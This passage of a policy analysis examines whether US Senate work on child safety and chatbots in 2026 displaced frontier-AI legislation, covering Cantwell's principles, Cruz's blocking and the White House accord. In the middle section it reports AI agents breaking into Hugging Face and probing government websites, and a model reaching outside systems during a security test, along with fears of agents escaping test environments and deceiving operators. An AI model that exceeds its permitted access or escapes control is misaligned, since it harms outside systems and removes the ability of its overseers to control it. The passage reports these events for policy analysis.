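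A day later Cruz blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Her bill was narrow and addressed a harm with obvious victims, rather than weapons or loss of control, but it got no further that week than a bill on frontier models.

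Maria Cantwell took a slower route, publishing six principles for AI legislation on October 7 but no bill. Under these principles, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards covering cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape their test environments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.

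Government and outside experts would also test models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon may require national-security expertise, while a private tester could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. Developers would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents.

The fifth principle covers protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions. This is close to what Brundage had wanted, a larger framework that includes risks to children. The proposal puts catastrophic risk first and adds child safety to it, which reverses the usual relationship between the two causes. But subjects are much easier to combine in a list of principles than in a bill. Cantwell had not settled how to enforce the standards, and the aide said the framework might become several bills.

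Cantwell was not part of Thune's talks, but she looked for Republican partners. She and Mike Rounds of South Dakota wrote to the heads of the White House's superintelligence task force and science office, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

By early December, about a month after the November election, the SAFE AI Act was still an outline and no markup of a frontier AI bill had been reported. No major child safety bill had become law either, including KOSA and the KIDS Act.

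### What put catastrophic risk on the agenda

Congress spent about a year working on chatbots and children before its leaders began serious talks on frontier models. That order fits Weiss's argument, but another event just before the talks became urgent may also explain the timing.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues describe how public attention to AI and cybersecurity in August turned into concern about loss of control in September. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

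The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a security test. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25.

The proposals that followed address these events closely. Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might escape human control, which was also Coxon's fear. Cantwell's standards would cover agents that escape testing, and developers would have to report unsafe self-improvement. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, for voluntary testing standards, but by October she wanted enforceable ones. The summer's incidents explain that change better than the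 chatbot cases do.

However, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the Great American AI Act draft both came before the Hugging Face break-in. The incidents therefore explain why senators tried to act in September 2026 better than they explain where the ideas came from.

Child-safety work may also have made some senators quicker to believe Coxon, because they had heard parents describe how companies ignored warnings. Josh Hawley and Amy Kremer had already linked child safety to frontier risk. To show a wider effect, a researcher would need to find members of Congress who had ignored frontier risk until a chatbot case changed their minds. Kennedy reportedly argued for his bill as a way to keep humans in control, not to protect children.

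### What would count as evidence of displacement

The cancelled markup came before the September failures but did not necessarily cause them. If child safety had displaced frontier rules, there should be other signs. The table compares some of these signs with the record up to early December 2026.

| Sign of displacement | What happened |
|---|---|
| A frontier bill had enough support but lost its place to a child-safety bill | Cruz cancelled an AI markup, but the negotiators still had no agreement two months later |
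| Senators lost interest in frontier rules after voting for child safety | Kennedy, Warner and Cantwell all pressed proposals after the August votes |
| States with chatbot laws did not go on to pass frontier laws | California and New York passed both, while Nebraska passed only a chatbot law |
| Negotiators gave up frontier rules to get child protections | The reported White House trade included KOSA but no frontier rules, and Tennessee's Senate version may have lost its frontier duties |

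The last row is the strongest evidence for displacement because it concerns bargaining rather than time. A committee that runs out of time can hold another markup in September, but a sponsor who trades away a frontier chapter has no reason to bring it back. The comparison between states is weaker evidence because most state legislatures pass far more bills than Congress and can more easily address both subjects.

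Voluntary promises may have been a bigger obstacle to frontier legislation than child safety was. According to Lau and colleagues, the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on September 29 committed their companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These commitments resemble what a frontier law might require, so a senator who disliked regulation could cite them as a reason to wait much more plausibly than he could cite parental controls.

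The next Congress should provide a better test. Democrats will control the Senate, and Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee, where she would schedule both child-safety and frontier bills. If she held back a frontier bill that had an agreed text and enough votes until KOSA had passed, that would be much better evidence of displacement than a markup cancelled while negotiators were still arguing over the bill's text.
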